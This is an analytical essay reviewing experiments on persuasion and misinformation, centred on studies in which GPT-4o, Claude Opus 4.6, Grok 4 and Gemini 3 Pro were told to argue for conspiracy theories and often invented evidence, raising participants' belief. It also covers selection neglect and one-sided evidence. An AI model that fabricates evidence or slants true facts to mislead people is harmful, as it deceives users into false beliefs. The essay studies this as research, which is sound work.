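### An AI that was free to lie

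Costello and colleagues studied conversations instead of articles, and claims that were overwhelmingly false. In four studies, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part. They typically sent four or five messages, and in the first three studies half the conversations lasted less than six minutes.

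OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. In the first study, the version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points. The second study, with 814 people, used the ordinary GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time, and the researchers' instructions again allowed it to invent evidence. When it had to argue for a theory, it attempted to persuade people in 97% of the conversations, and belief rose by 11.9 points (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 13.4). When it argued against a theory, belief fell by 12.9 points (10.8 to 15.0).

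One participant in this study began 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails, supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, an AI rebutted the false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

Few people moved that far, but the corrections also worked on average. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. The correcting AI had a transcript of the earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. This kind of correction works well against invented evidence, but it has much less to rebut in an accurate, one-sided argument.

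In the third study, with 818 people, GPT-4o was no longer allowed to invent evidence and had to use accurate arguments. When it argued for the theories, belief rose by 4.55 points, a little over a third of the rise in the second study. When it argued against them, belief fell by 10.98 points, which was not significantly different from the earlier result.

To test whether GPT-4o had followed the instruction, the researchers had another AI system with web access score its checkable claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and they counted any claim below 40 as false. In GPT-4o's case for the theories, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% in the second study to 5.9% in the third. In its case against them, the share barely changed, from 4.5% to 4.0%, because GPT-4o had relied on few false claims there to begin with.

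In both studies, GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words and made about 12 substantive, checkable claims per conversation. The truthful version was therefore less persuasive because of something about the claims themselves or how GPT-4o presented them, not because it contained less.

### Refusals and weaker arguments

The fall from 11.9 to 4.55 points partly reflects GPT-4o sometimes arguing for the theory less persuasively, and partly reflects it sometimes not arguing for the theory at all.

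Under the truth instruction, it failed to make the case for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. When the researchers read such conversations, they found that GPT-4o had often begun presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these cases. From these figures it's possible to estimate the average rise in the other 85.2%:

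(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points

About 4.1 points of the 7.35-point drop came from weaker persuasion (11.9 down to 7.8) and about 3.3 from refusals and reversals (7.8 down to 4.55). Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to GPT-4o's refusal to comply, but by this calculation refusals and reversals together account for slightly less than half of it.

Their own comparison of compliant conversations gives a similar result. When GPT-4o did argue for a theory under the truth instruction, its persuasive effect was 64% of the standard model's and 57% of that of the version without safeguards.

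The 64% may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o probably refused most often when a theory had little accurate evidence in its favour, which would leave mostly theories that were easier to support. To deal with this problem when comparing arguments for and against the theories, the researchers evaluated how GPT-4o would have responded to the opposite instruction. They kept only conversations in which it argued for the theory or would have done so if asked. In this matched group, the case for a theory shifted belief by 3.1 points less than the case against it. The confidence interval of 0.06 to 6.12 points barely excludes zero, so the evidence that the truth had an advantage is weak.

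The comparison is also weaker because the researchers recruited each study's participants separately. The average age was 58.9 in the second study and 48.0 in the third, and differences between the samples could have affected the results. They probably didn't have much effect, since arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both studies and age didn't reliably predict how far people's beliefs moved.

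The third study also had no preregistration of its own. An earlier version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) described all three experiments as preregistered. The revised version labels every result of the third study exploratory, but says the researchers had settled on the new instruction before collecting any data.

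### True claims and false conclusions

Costello and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o used true statements to mislead in the third study, by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

They tested this further by looking at the quarter of conversations in each study in which GPT-4o's case for the theory was most accurate. Belief in these conversations rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The increases in the first two studies were almost as large as those across all conversations. GPT-4o could evidently persuade people without many falsehoods.

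This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because nobody assigned conversations to be accurate or inaccurate. Some theories have more true facts in their favour than others, and those theories may be easier to believe anyway. A conversation can also have a high average accuracy score even if one invented claim caused most of the change in belief.

The most accurate conversations were more than twice as persuasive in the second study as in the third, which is also odd, because the two should have been closer if only accuracy mattered. Perhaps the "accurate" conversations of an AI that is free to lie still contain a few falsehoods at crucial points. Or perhaps an AI told to be truthful also hedges more, and so makes a weaker case from the same facts. Giving people identical facts with and without hedging could help distinguish these explanations.

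Costello and colleagues distinguish between an argument's local truth (whether each claim in it is true) and its global truth (whether its conclusion is true). Someone could use only true statements about the Luzerne County ballots to argue that the election was being stolen, and a claim-by-claim fact-check would give that argument a nearly perfect score.

In the fourth study, 1,272 people talked with one of four leading models of the time, which again had permission to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three models usually complied, and how much they lied had no obvious connection with how much they persuaded:

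- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its claims for the theories were false.
- xAI's Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82.1% false claims.
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points with 88.6% false claims.

The model that used falsehoods least was the most persuasive of the three. This could easily be a coincidence, because the confidence intervals overlap and there are only three models, which differ in many other ways. Still, the result shows that an AI can use falsehoods for most of its case without being visibly more persuasive than one that uses far fewer.

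### From belief to sharing

Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth study also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it.

The truth had a clear advantage in what people were willing to post. After an AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After an AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and chance could explain either increase. Participants who had come to believe a theory were apparently still wary of promoting it in public.

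That matters for total impact, because a belief that nobody passes on affects only one person. But most of these conversations were full of outright falsehoods. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hold back because sharing false content can damage their reputation. If so, they may be less cautious with an accurate article from a respected newspaper, like those Goel and colleagues found were shared by people who also shared fake news. The conversation study didn't ask participants to share selective facts, so it leaves that possibility open.

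### How people rated the AI that misled them

In the first study, participants rated the AI that argued for the theory higher than the AI that argued against it, both for the strength of its arguments (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and for telling them something new (6.15 compared with 5.14 out of 10). Low ratings therefore could not have served as a warning that its arguments were misleading. Participants also found it more collaborative, and they judged the two sides about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading one.

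The second study gave similar results, although the difference in trust could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues offer two explanations. A case for a conspiracy theory may seem more informative because it is more surprising. People had also chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against a theory was disagreeing with the person who chose it.

Their pooled analysis gives the opposite result. It combines the compliant conversations from all four studies and merges the ratings for argument strength, new information, collaboration and lack of bias into one score. On this score, people rated the AI that argued against the theory 0.23 standard deviations higher (0.16 to 0.30). Trust was also slightly higher on that side, by 0.09.

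These results are hard to reconcile. The first two studies supplied about half of the compliant conversations, and their participants favoured the misleading AI by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations on three of the four questions. For the pooled score to favour the truthful AI by 0.23, participants in the later two studies would have to favour it by about 0.7. The newer models and the truth instruction might have had such an effect, but the article's discussion still describes the misleading AI as the better liked one. Until the reversal is explained, neither result is a sound basis for claiming that people prefer either kind of AI.

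In the pooled analysis, the gap in ratings between the two sides didn't vary significantly with how many falsehoods a conversation contained. People seem to have responded more to which side the AI took and how it argued than to whether its claims were true. That is understandable, since they had only a few minutes and no easy way to check a dozen claims.

People who reported more trust in AI shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the AI argued, while frequent users of AI shifted less. Political identification and age made no reliable difference.

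### Experiments in which truth was more persuasive

Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In four experiments with 4,607 participants, messages written to be truthful were more persuasive than messages written to be false, and people were more willing to share them.

*New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments in which writers produced short messages. Two experiments asked for messages that would convince others of a claim, and two asked for messages that would attract attention. Human participants wrote the messages in one experiment of each kind, and GPT-3.5, which is much older than current AI models, wrote them in the other. Some writers had to use information they believed to be true, some had to use information they believed to be false,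 and some could write whatever they liked. A separate group then read and rated the messages.

Truthful messages moved readers further towards the claim than false ones, which often made them believe it less. Writers who were free to lie mostly chose to be truthful. They were slightly less truthful when trying to attract attention, but this didn't make people more interested in their messages or more willing to share them.

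The false messages in these experiments were at a disadvantage because their writers had to rely on information they thought was false, which can easily make a message worse. A real liar can use true statements wherever they help and invent only what is missing. Costello and colleagues gave their AI that freedom, and in the second study more than three-quarters of its claims supporting the conspiracy theories were not rated false. Being allowed to lie adds options without removing any, so a skilled persuader should do at least as well with that permission as without it.

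Some of the truthful messages may also have been selective, because writers in the persuasion experiments had a claim to defend and didn't have to mention facts against it. Fay and colleagues measured whether readers moved towards the claim, which doesn't show whether their beliefs became more accurate.

Results from other comparisons of true and false statements depend heavily on the material. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, a study with 40,968 ratings of climate statements, also found an advantage for true statements, with false ones receiving 1.19 points less agreement and scoring 0.93 points lower for persuasiveness. In the combined analysis, adding a persuasion technique lowered agreement with true statements by 0.15 points and with false ones by about 0.04.

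But people can agree with a statement without shifting their broader beliefs. Two readers might both accept that seven discarded ballots showed votes for Trump, yet one draws no conclusion from it and the other concludes that there was a plot. A study that measures only agreement with the statement can't distinguish between them.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) points in the other direction. Participants saw news headlines and trivia statements with an AI's verdict and an explanation. One false headline claimed that Michelle Obama thought she and her husband deserved seats on the Supreme Court. The deceptive explanation included an invented quotation from a Democratic fundraiser. The honest explanation called the matter disputed and then discussed Barack Obama's nominees to the court, which were irrelevant to the claim.

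The researchers classed the deceptive explanation as logically valid and the honest one as invalid. That makes the lie the better argument, so its success wouldn't show that lying itself is persuasive. The result for that headline might have been different if the honest explanation had been clear and relevant.

### What people expect of the truth

*Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) tests most people's expectation that the truth is more convincing than a lie, and argues that this expectation is exaggerated.

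The researchers first described three everyday situations to 1,011 Americans. In one, a car seller tells a buyer that no dog has ever travelled in the car. Participants thought the buyer would believe this 46% of the time if it was true and 27% of the time if it was false, even though the seller says the same thing in both cases. When a guest praises a friend's cooking, participants expected the friend to believe it 98% of the time if it was true and 71% of the time if it was false.

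To compare such expectations with reality, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia had 100 students each record two 30-second videos. In one, the student described a real story from the front page of the New York Times. In the other, the student saw a blank screen and had to make up a news event or admit that the screen was blank. Nearly all made something up. Students earned $10 if they convinced a viewer that they were describing real news. Another 193 people, who were paid for accuracy, then watched 20 videos each and guessed which were true.

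The students expected viewers to believe their true videos 67% of the time and their false ones 51% of the time. Viewers actually believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. The students' average estimate was therefore close for the false videos but too high for the true ones. They also could not predict which of their lies viewers would believe.

In a third experiment, 276 students chose which kind of video to make. When a successful lie paid $20 and a successful truth $10, 67% chose the truth. When the payments stayed the same but students no longer had to convince anyone, 18% chose the truth. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that people are honest partly because they think honesty persuades.

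The payments could also explain much of this change. By the students' own average estimates, a lie was worth 0.51 × $20 = $10.20 when they had to convince a viewer, and the truth was worth 0.67 × $10 = $6.70, so lying gained them about $3.50. Once they no longer had to convince anyone, lying gained them a guaranteed $10. With correct expectations, the gain from lying to a viewer would have been $4.80, still far below $10. Overconfidence in the truth may have kept some students honest, but the larger and safer reward for lying probably explains more of the change.

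Participants in the experiment could not use real news to mislead. Outside the laboratory people can, and someone who dislikes lying and expects the truth to be more convincing has two reasons to do so. This fits Rogers and colleagues' finding that executives paltered more often than they lied.

### Informing, slanting and lying

Much of the apparent disagreement between these experiments arises because they compare different kinds of messages. For example, a message meant to inform people about the Luzerne County ballots would report that a temporary worker had thrown away nine military ballots by mistake. A slanted but true message would report that federal investigators were looking into discarded Trump ballots. A lie would claim that thousands of ballots had ended up in dumpsters.

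Fay and colleagues found that persuasion depended mainly on how true a message seemed, which means a lie can fail because readers doubt it. But the slanted message about the ballots can seem just as true as the informative one, because every statement in it is correct. A misleading message can therefore share truth's advantage over falsehood, and an experiment that groups messages only by whether their contents are true will not reveal this.

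Allen and colleagues compare the slanted message with the lie, as do Costello and colleagues across their second and third studies. Within the third study, Costello and colleagues also compare slanting with something close to informing, since the AI that argued against the theories used accurate claims to defend a conclusion that was nearly always right. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia test whether people believe the speaker, not what those people conclude about the world. Viewers who can't tell a real news story from an invented one may not change their opinions after watching either.

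The one real difference left is that lies added nothing detectable in articles but made the case about 1.6 times as persuasive in conversations. The supply of useful facts probably explains part of this. A writer can find 16 accurate facts on either side of an interest-rate rise, but someone defending a theory that is almost certainly false has fewer and gains more by inventing some. If so, selective facts should come closest to matching lies on subjects with real evidence on both sides. Nobody has yet tested this by varying the supply of facts within a single experiment.

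| Study | Treatment | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues, 2025 | Articles slanted with exaggerations or fabrications | Articles slanted with selective facts | Feelings and opinions | Lies had a large effect, but no larger than selective facts |
| Tohidi, companion experiment | Accurate articles with one selection of facts and tone | Accurate articles with a different selection and tone | Policy views and emotional responses | Selection and tone shifted both, more so when negative |
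| Costello and colleagues, studies 1 and 2 | AI free to lie, arguing for a conspiracy theory | The same AI arguing against it | Belief in the theory, 0 to 100 | Rises of 13.6 and 11.9 points; falls of 12.1 and 12.9 |
| Costello and colleagues, study 3 | AI told to be accurate, arguing for a theory | AI free to lie, from study 2 | Belief in the theory, 0 to 100 | Rise of 4.55 points instead of 11.9; 64% of the effect when the AI complied |
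| Costello and colleagues, study 3 | AI told to be accurate, arguing for a theory | AI told to be accurate, arguing against it | Belief in the theory, 0 to 100 | Rise of 4.55 points; fall of 10.98 |
| Fay and colleagues | Messages based on information the writer believed true | Messages based on information the writer believed false | Belief in a claim, ratings and willingness to share | True messages persuaded more; false ones often lowered belief |
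| *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* | False climate statements | True climate statements | Agreement and rated persuasiveness | False statements scored 1.19 and 0.93 points lower |
| *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* | Deceptive AI explanations | Honest AI explanations | Belief in headlines and trivia statements | Deceptive explanations were more convincing |
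| Gneezy and Serra-Garcia | Videos about real news | Videos about invented news | Whether viewers believed the speaker | 56% believed true videos and 52% false ones; speakers expected 67% and 51% |

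## Why do readers fail to allow for what a message leaves out?

A reader could in principle allow for the slant in an article. Facts that a writer picked because they favour one side deserve less weight than the same facts picked at random. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much less. In experiments, many people make only part of this adjustment or none of it.

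Suppose ten studies have tested a claim. Each study has a 60% chance of supporting the claim if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. A reader initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. A writer then describes three of the studies, all favourable, and gets every detail right.

How far the reader should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this message if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. From a starting point of 50%, Bayes' rule gives:

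belief = likelihood ratio ÷ (1 + likelihood ratio)

A single favourable study picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A reader who treats all three studies as a random sample cubes 1.5, gets 3.38 and ends up 77% confident.

Another reader knows that the writer supports the claim and would have shown three favourable studies whenever at least three existed. This reader learns only that at least three of the ten studies were favourable. The chance of that is 98.8% if the claim is true and 83.3% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.19, and the three accurate citations should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to about 54%.

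If the other seven studies all went against the claim, each has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, and the full record supports a belief of only 16%.

| What the reader takes the message to be | Likelihood ratio | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three studies picked at random | 1.5³ ≈ 3.38 | 77% |
| Three favourable studies that the writer would show whenever three existed | 0.988 ÷ 0.833 ≈ 1.19 | 54% |
| The full record, with three of ten favourable | 1.5³ × (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.20 | 16% |

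The omission effect is 61 points for the first reader (77 − 16) and 38 points for the second (54 − 16). Knowing how the writer chose the studies removes 23 points of the error, but the second reader still doesn't know what the missing studies found. That reader also needed to know that ten studies existed and what the writer was trying to do, and a news article or an AI answer often reveals neither.

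### When silence should count as bad news

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which a careful reader can work out everything the message leaves out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold information about a product. In the model's equilibrium, where everyone correctly anticipates what everyone else will do, buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable.

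The ten studies show why. Suppose the writer has unlimited space and wants the reader's belief to be as high as possible, and the reader knows this. A writer with ten favourable studies would show all ten. Anyone who shows fewer must therefore have at most nine, so a writer with nine does best to show all nine. The same reasoning applies at each number down to three. A reader who sees three favourable studies can therefore conclude that there are only three, and should immediately set their belief at 16%.

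In practice, a message may be short because the writer ran out of facts or out of space. The reader should end up near 16% in the first case and near 54% in the second. Readers often can't tell which case applies, but neither justifies 77%.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the prediction in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose it or say nothing, and a receiver had to respond. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, and their stated beliefs matched their actions.

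Senders' expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average, and were strongly related to how much the senders withheld. The students in Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's video experiment, by contrast, overestimated how often viewers would believe their true stories. People may be better at predicting how others will react to an omission than whether others will believe a true story, although the two tasks differ too much to compare directly.

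### Hearing one side of a court case

Receivers in a disclosure game have to notice that the sender's silence is informative. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, removed that difficulty by repeatedly telling people that they were seeing only one side.

In the first experiment, 137 students read about six legal cases. In one, a union representative named David Thornton was visiting a drugstore when a manager told him to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Thornton refused, the police arrested him for trespassing, and he later sued the store for false arrest. All the students read a neutral summary. Some then read only the plaintiff's arguments, some read only the defendant's, and a group called the jury read both and voted. Everyone estimated how many of 20 jury members had sided with the plaintiff.

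The arguments added no facts to the summary and were easy to predict. For instance, the store argued that its union contract allowed it to keep such conversations off the shop floor, a rule the summary mentioned. A student who had read only Thornton's side could have worked out most of the store's reply.

Students who had read only the plaintiff's side nevertheless estimated 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, compared with 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's side. People who had read both sides estimated 11.3. In a third experiment, with 203 students, actors argued two of the cases on video for nearly four minutes a side. The average estimate was 12.6 votes for the plaintiff among students who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 among those who heard only the defendant's and 9.9 among those who heard both.

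People who had seen one side were also more confident than those who had seen both. The researchers asked each student for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. In the first experiment the range averaged 10.4 votes after one side and 11.1 after both, and the difference was the same size in the video experiment. The difference is small, but students who had seen only one side should have given wider ranges, because they had more to be unsure about. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people base their confidence on how well their information fits together, and one lawyer's case fits together better than two lawyers' cases do.

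Readers who saw only one side weren't always less accurate. In the first experiment, those who had read only the defendant's arguments predicted the votes as accurately as those who had read everything. This looks like luck, because people who had read both sides overestimated the plaintiff's support by about 1.8 votes, and the defendant's arguments lowered estimates by a similar amount. A selective message can leave readers closer to the truth if it counteracts an error they already make.

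The effect of seeing only one side was also largest in cases where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. The correlation between the size of the bias and the gap in persuasiveness was −0.75. Six cases are too few to establish this firmly, but the pattern fits the idea that selective facts come closest to matching the effect of lies on subjects with real evidence on both sides.

### Numbers that people didn't see

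Brenner and colleagues couldn't calculate how far each student should have adjusted, because a legal argument has no exact correct weight. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used numbers instead, so the right answer could be calculated. Selection neglect is the error of treating selected information as if nobody had selected it.

In an experiment at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants earned more the closer they came to guessing the average of the six. They first saw one of the numbers and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their answer, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew these rules and had to pass a test on them before starting.

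In one task, a typical participant saw 150, guessed high and was then shown 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers had to be below 100, because the computer would otherwise have shown them, and a number below 100 is 70 on average. The best estimate is therefore:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

Participants in this group guessed 119.4 on average, almost halfway between the correct answer and the average of the numbers on the screen. A control group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones, and guessed 109.8. The first group could have worked out everything the control group was shown.

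This task produced the largest gap of the eight, but the errors went in the same direction in all of them. Enke summarises them with a neglect parameter, χ:

belief = (1 − χ) × correct estimate + χ × average of the visible numbers

χ is 0 when participants fully adjust for the missing numbers and 1 when they don't adjust at all. Compared with the control group, participants who saw selected numbers had an average χ of about 0.4 to 0.6.

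For the ten studies, a χ of 0.5 would put the average reader at about 66%, midway between 54% and 77%, but hardly any individual readers might be near that figure. About half of Enke's participants answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of these either adjusted fully for the missing evidence or didn't adjust at all. An average shift can therefore combine one group of readers who were barely affected with another who took the selected evidence entirely at face value. The remaining participants were inconsistent from task to task, but they also leaned towards neglecting what was missing.

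Enke thinks many people ignored numbers they knew existed because those numbers often didn't come to mind at all, and two further experiments support this. Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle for most of them, since almost 80% gave the right answer when asked directly for the average of numbers above or below 100.

One experiment hid four of eight numbers at random, so participants didn't have to correct for selection. They only had to remember that the hidden numbers would average 100. Many again averaged only the numbers they could see, and neglect did not differ significantly from before.

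The other experiment changed the visible numbers while keeping the hidden ones equally easy to infer. Some participants averaged awkward numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. In both cases, any missing number was 70. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower when the visible numbers were simple, presumably because people had more attention left for what was missing. Nobody in these experiments read any text, so it is only a guess that an answer packed with specific details could make readers less likely to ask what it omits.

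Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, report strong evidence that the same error, selection neglect, also occurs outside number-guessing tasks. They studied an investment game where people learned from other investors' outcomes.

Ordinary readers may do better or worse than Enke's participants. They rarely know the rule someone used to choose the facts, which makes it harder to adjust for what was left out. But they may distrust a politician or an advertiser more than anyone would distrust a random draw.

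Favourable evidence can also backfire. Brown University (2011) describes experiments by Sloman, Fernbach and Darlow in which people given weak evidence for a prediction sometimes considered it less likely than people given no evidence. In one example, a $250 tax credit is the evidence for a prediction about hybrid and electric cars. A reader who expects writers to lead with their best evidence has good reason to be unimpressed, as in Milgrom's model. But the small credit may also stop the reader from thinking of other reasons to buy such a car, which would again be a failure to consider what the message leaves out. On either explanation, a selective message must contain reasonably strong facts to persuade.

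### Implied claims and misleading headlines in memory

The mistake discussed so far is giving accurate facts too much weight. Readers can also remember a message as making a stronger claim than it did.

In *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language to the Strength*, Harris, McCoy and colleagues (1987) had 103 students read a story about a drive through traffic that included 16 advertising slogans. For each student, eight slogans stated a claim outright, such as "Eradicold cures the flu", and eight only implied it, as in "Eradicold fights the flu". Which slogans were direct varied between students.

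The students later filled in the missing words of the slogans from memory. Those who had read implied claims wrote direct ones almost as often as implied ones, an average of 1.86 times out of eight compared with 2.06. Students who had read direct claims wrote direct ones 2.17 times, which was not significantly more often. About half the answers were blank or fitted neither version, so this comparison covers only the slogans that people more or less remembered.

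The students also took a multiple-choice test with two direct and two implied options per slogan. They picked a direct claim about 45% of the time after reading an implied one, and an implied claim about 33% of the time after reading a direct one. The abstract says the second error "seldom occurred", though it made up a third of answers. Someone guessing would make either error half the time, so the gap of about 11 percentage points is more informative than the 45% figure. Even that gap could come partly from people choosing the firmer-sounding option when they had forgotten the slogan. The fill-in test offered no options to choose from, and its results differed in the same direction.

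A headline can have a similar effect even on people who read the whole article. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) studied headlines that emphasise a secondary point. In the first experiment, as described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian students read articles about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. Each article reported a slight recent rise and a much larger long-term fall. Some students saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and others saw a misleading one, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". On a later quiz about the articles, students averaged 58% after the matching headline and 46% after the misleading one.

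Poorer memory didn't necessarily lead to false conclusions. StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) quotes a New Yorker article saying that readers of the factual articles still drew sound inferences, because the mismatch was obvious enough to correct for. Pacific Standard reports that the headline had no effect on memory for opinion pieces. Ecker and colleagues report effects on readers' reasoning overall, so these probably came from the opinion pieces.

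In a second experiment, 47 students read crime reports, each with a photo of someone involved. When the headline was about the perpetrator, students rated photos of victims and prosecutors more negatively than they did otherwise. Both experiments were small, and the size of their effects is uncertain. Participants also read the articles, whereas many Facebook users see only the headline and miss the facts that could correct it.

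### What gives factual detail its force

Evidence from conversations with AI suggests that persuasion comes mostly from the facts presented, rather than from style or a friendly tone. Readers might give selected facts less weight if style or tone mattered more.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory described it and explained why they believed it. An AI then argued against it. The researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

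In the first experiment, the standard conversation with a GPT-4 model lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 13.1). Most changes made no detectable difference:

- When the AI was told to inform people instead of persuading them, belief fell by 11.6 points.
- When the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, it fell by 11.9.
- When participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, it fell by 9.1.
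- When the AI kept its answers short, it fell by 13.8.

The only change that clearly weakened the effect was making the AI persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Belief then fell by 3.8 points (1.4 to 6.3), about a third as much. The AI still said the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation instead of about 13.

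The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and added a control group that talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points. Back-and-forth may therefore help, but most of the effect remains without it, so written answers with similar content could plausibly have a similar influence.

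Analysis of the AI's messages points to the same explanation. Beliefs weakened more in conversations where the AI relied more on facts and rebuttals, or cited more sources and experts. Building rapport and telling stories made no difference. But these strategies were not randomly assigned within each condition, so the link between citing sources and persuasion may not be causal.

The short answers used about half as many words as the standard ones and contained about a third fewer claims, with no visible loss of effect. The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so adding more facts may still help moderately. Costello and colleagues think that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than supplying a lot of it.

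They also mention two studies in which facts were central to political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that telling an AI to use a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective way to persuade people on British political issues. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI canvassers in that year's Canadian and Polish elections were far less persuasive when they couldn't make factual claims.

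A writer can exploit selection neglect by quoting many facts. In the ten-studies example, a reader who takes quoted studies at face value is 77% confident in the claim after three favourable studies and 92% confident after six. A careful reader should also become more confident, because six favourable studies are harder to find if the claim is false. But if the writer would show six whenever six existed, the careful reader should be only about 79% confident.

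*Just the Facts* tested only arguments against conspiracy theories. Most of those theories were probably false, so the facts generally moved people closer to the truth. In the truth-constrained conversations, GPT-4o had to argue for such theories with accurate claims, and the facts moved people further from the truth. Making readers less responsive to facts would help protect them from being misled this way, but it would also make arguments against false theories less persuasive.

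Distrust of AI doesn't offer much protection either. Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment with two earlier ones and found that people who trusted AI more shifted further. But people with fairly low trust, one standard deviation below average, still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group.

### Warnings, feedback and seeing both sides

If missing information often doesn't come to mind, a reminder should help. In their fourth experiment, Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one side of two court cases. Half of them first said whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. With that question, the gap between those who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7, or by about 60%. On average, students expected the unseen side to be only slightly weaker than the one they had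 read, so they evidently had a reasonable view of it once asked.

Enke tried an even simpler reminder, a one-line instruction on the screen to pay attention to the numbers participants weren't shown. Median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. The median probably fell further because the reminder worked very well for some people and hardly at all for others.

Both reminders worked in settings where people could work out what was missing. The students could guess a lawyer's reply from the case summary, and Enke's participants knew the hidden numbers were on the other side of 100. A reminder would do less for someone reading about the discarded ballots in Luzerne County. That reader might wonder what the headline left out, but could hardly guess that there were nine ballots and that the worker had made a mistake.

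The evidence is mixed on whether feedback helps people allow for omissions. Jin and colleagues found too little scepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback", which implies that people learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly find out what was behind it. Enke gave participants six practice tasks, told them the correct average and their earnings after each one, and found no improvement. Learning may have been harder there, because even a perfectly reasoned estimate often missed the true average by several points. Enke's participants also mostly stuck to their answers after seeing that others had reached different conclusions from the same information. In everyday life, readers seldom find out what an article omitted, so they have little chance to learn from experience.

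Warnings and corrections aimed at a specific piece of misinformation are more common than reminders about missing evidence. Most research on them has used explicitly stated misinformation, as *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016) points out. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* tested warnings given in advance (prebunking) and corrections given afterwards (debunking) on both kinds. People relied more on explicit than on implied misinformation, with or without these interventions. So implied falsehoods are not always more powerful, even if fact-checkers find them harder to object to.

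Showing people what was missing was the most reliable remedy in these experiments. Enke's control group saw only a rough version of the hidden numbers, 70 or 130 instead of the exact figure, and 80% of its members were best described as adjusting fully. In Brenner and colleagues' work, people who read both sides were less confident than people who read one side, and at least as accurate. In the example of the ten studies, one sentence saying that the other seven went against the claim would be enough, even if the reader knew nothing about the writer's motives.

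However, a message can show both sides and still misrepresent the full record. A writer who quotes one favourable and one unfavourable study for balance leaves the reader at 50%, because the two likelihood ratios cancel out. If three of the ten studies were favourable, 50% is 34 points too high.

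## What happens when raters judge AI answers that cite sources?

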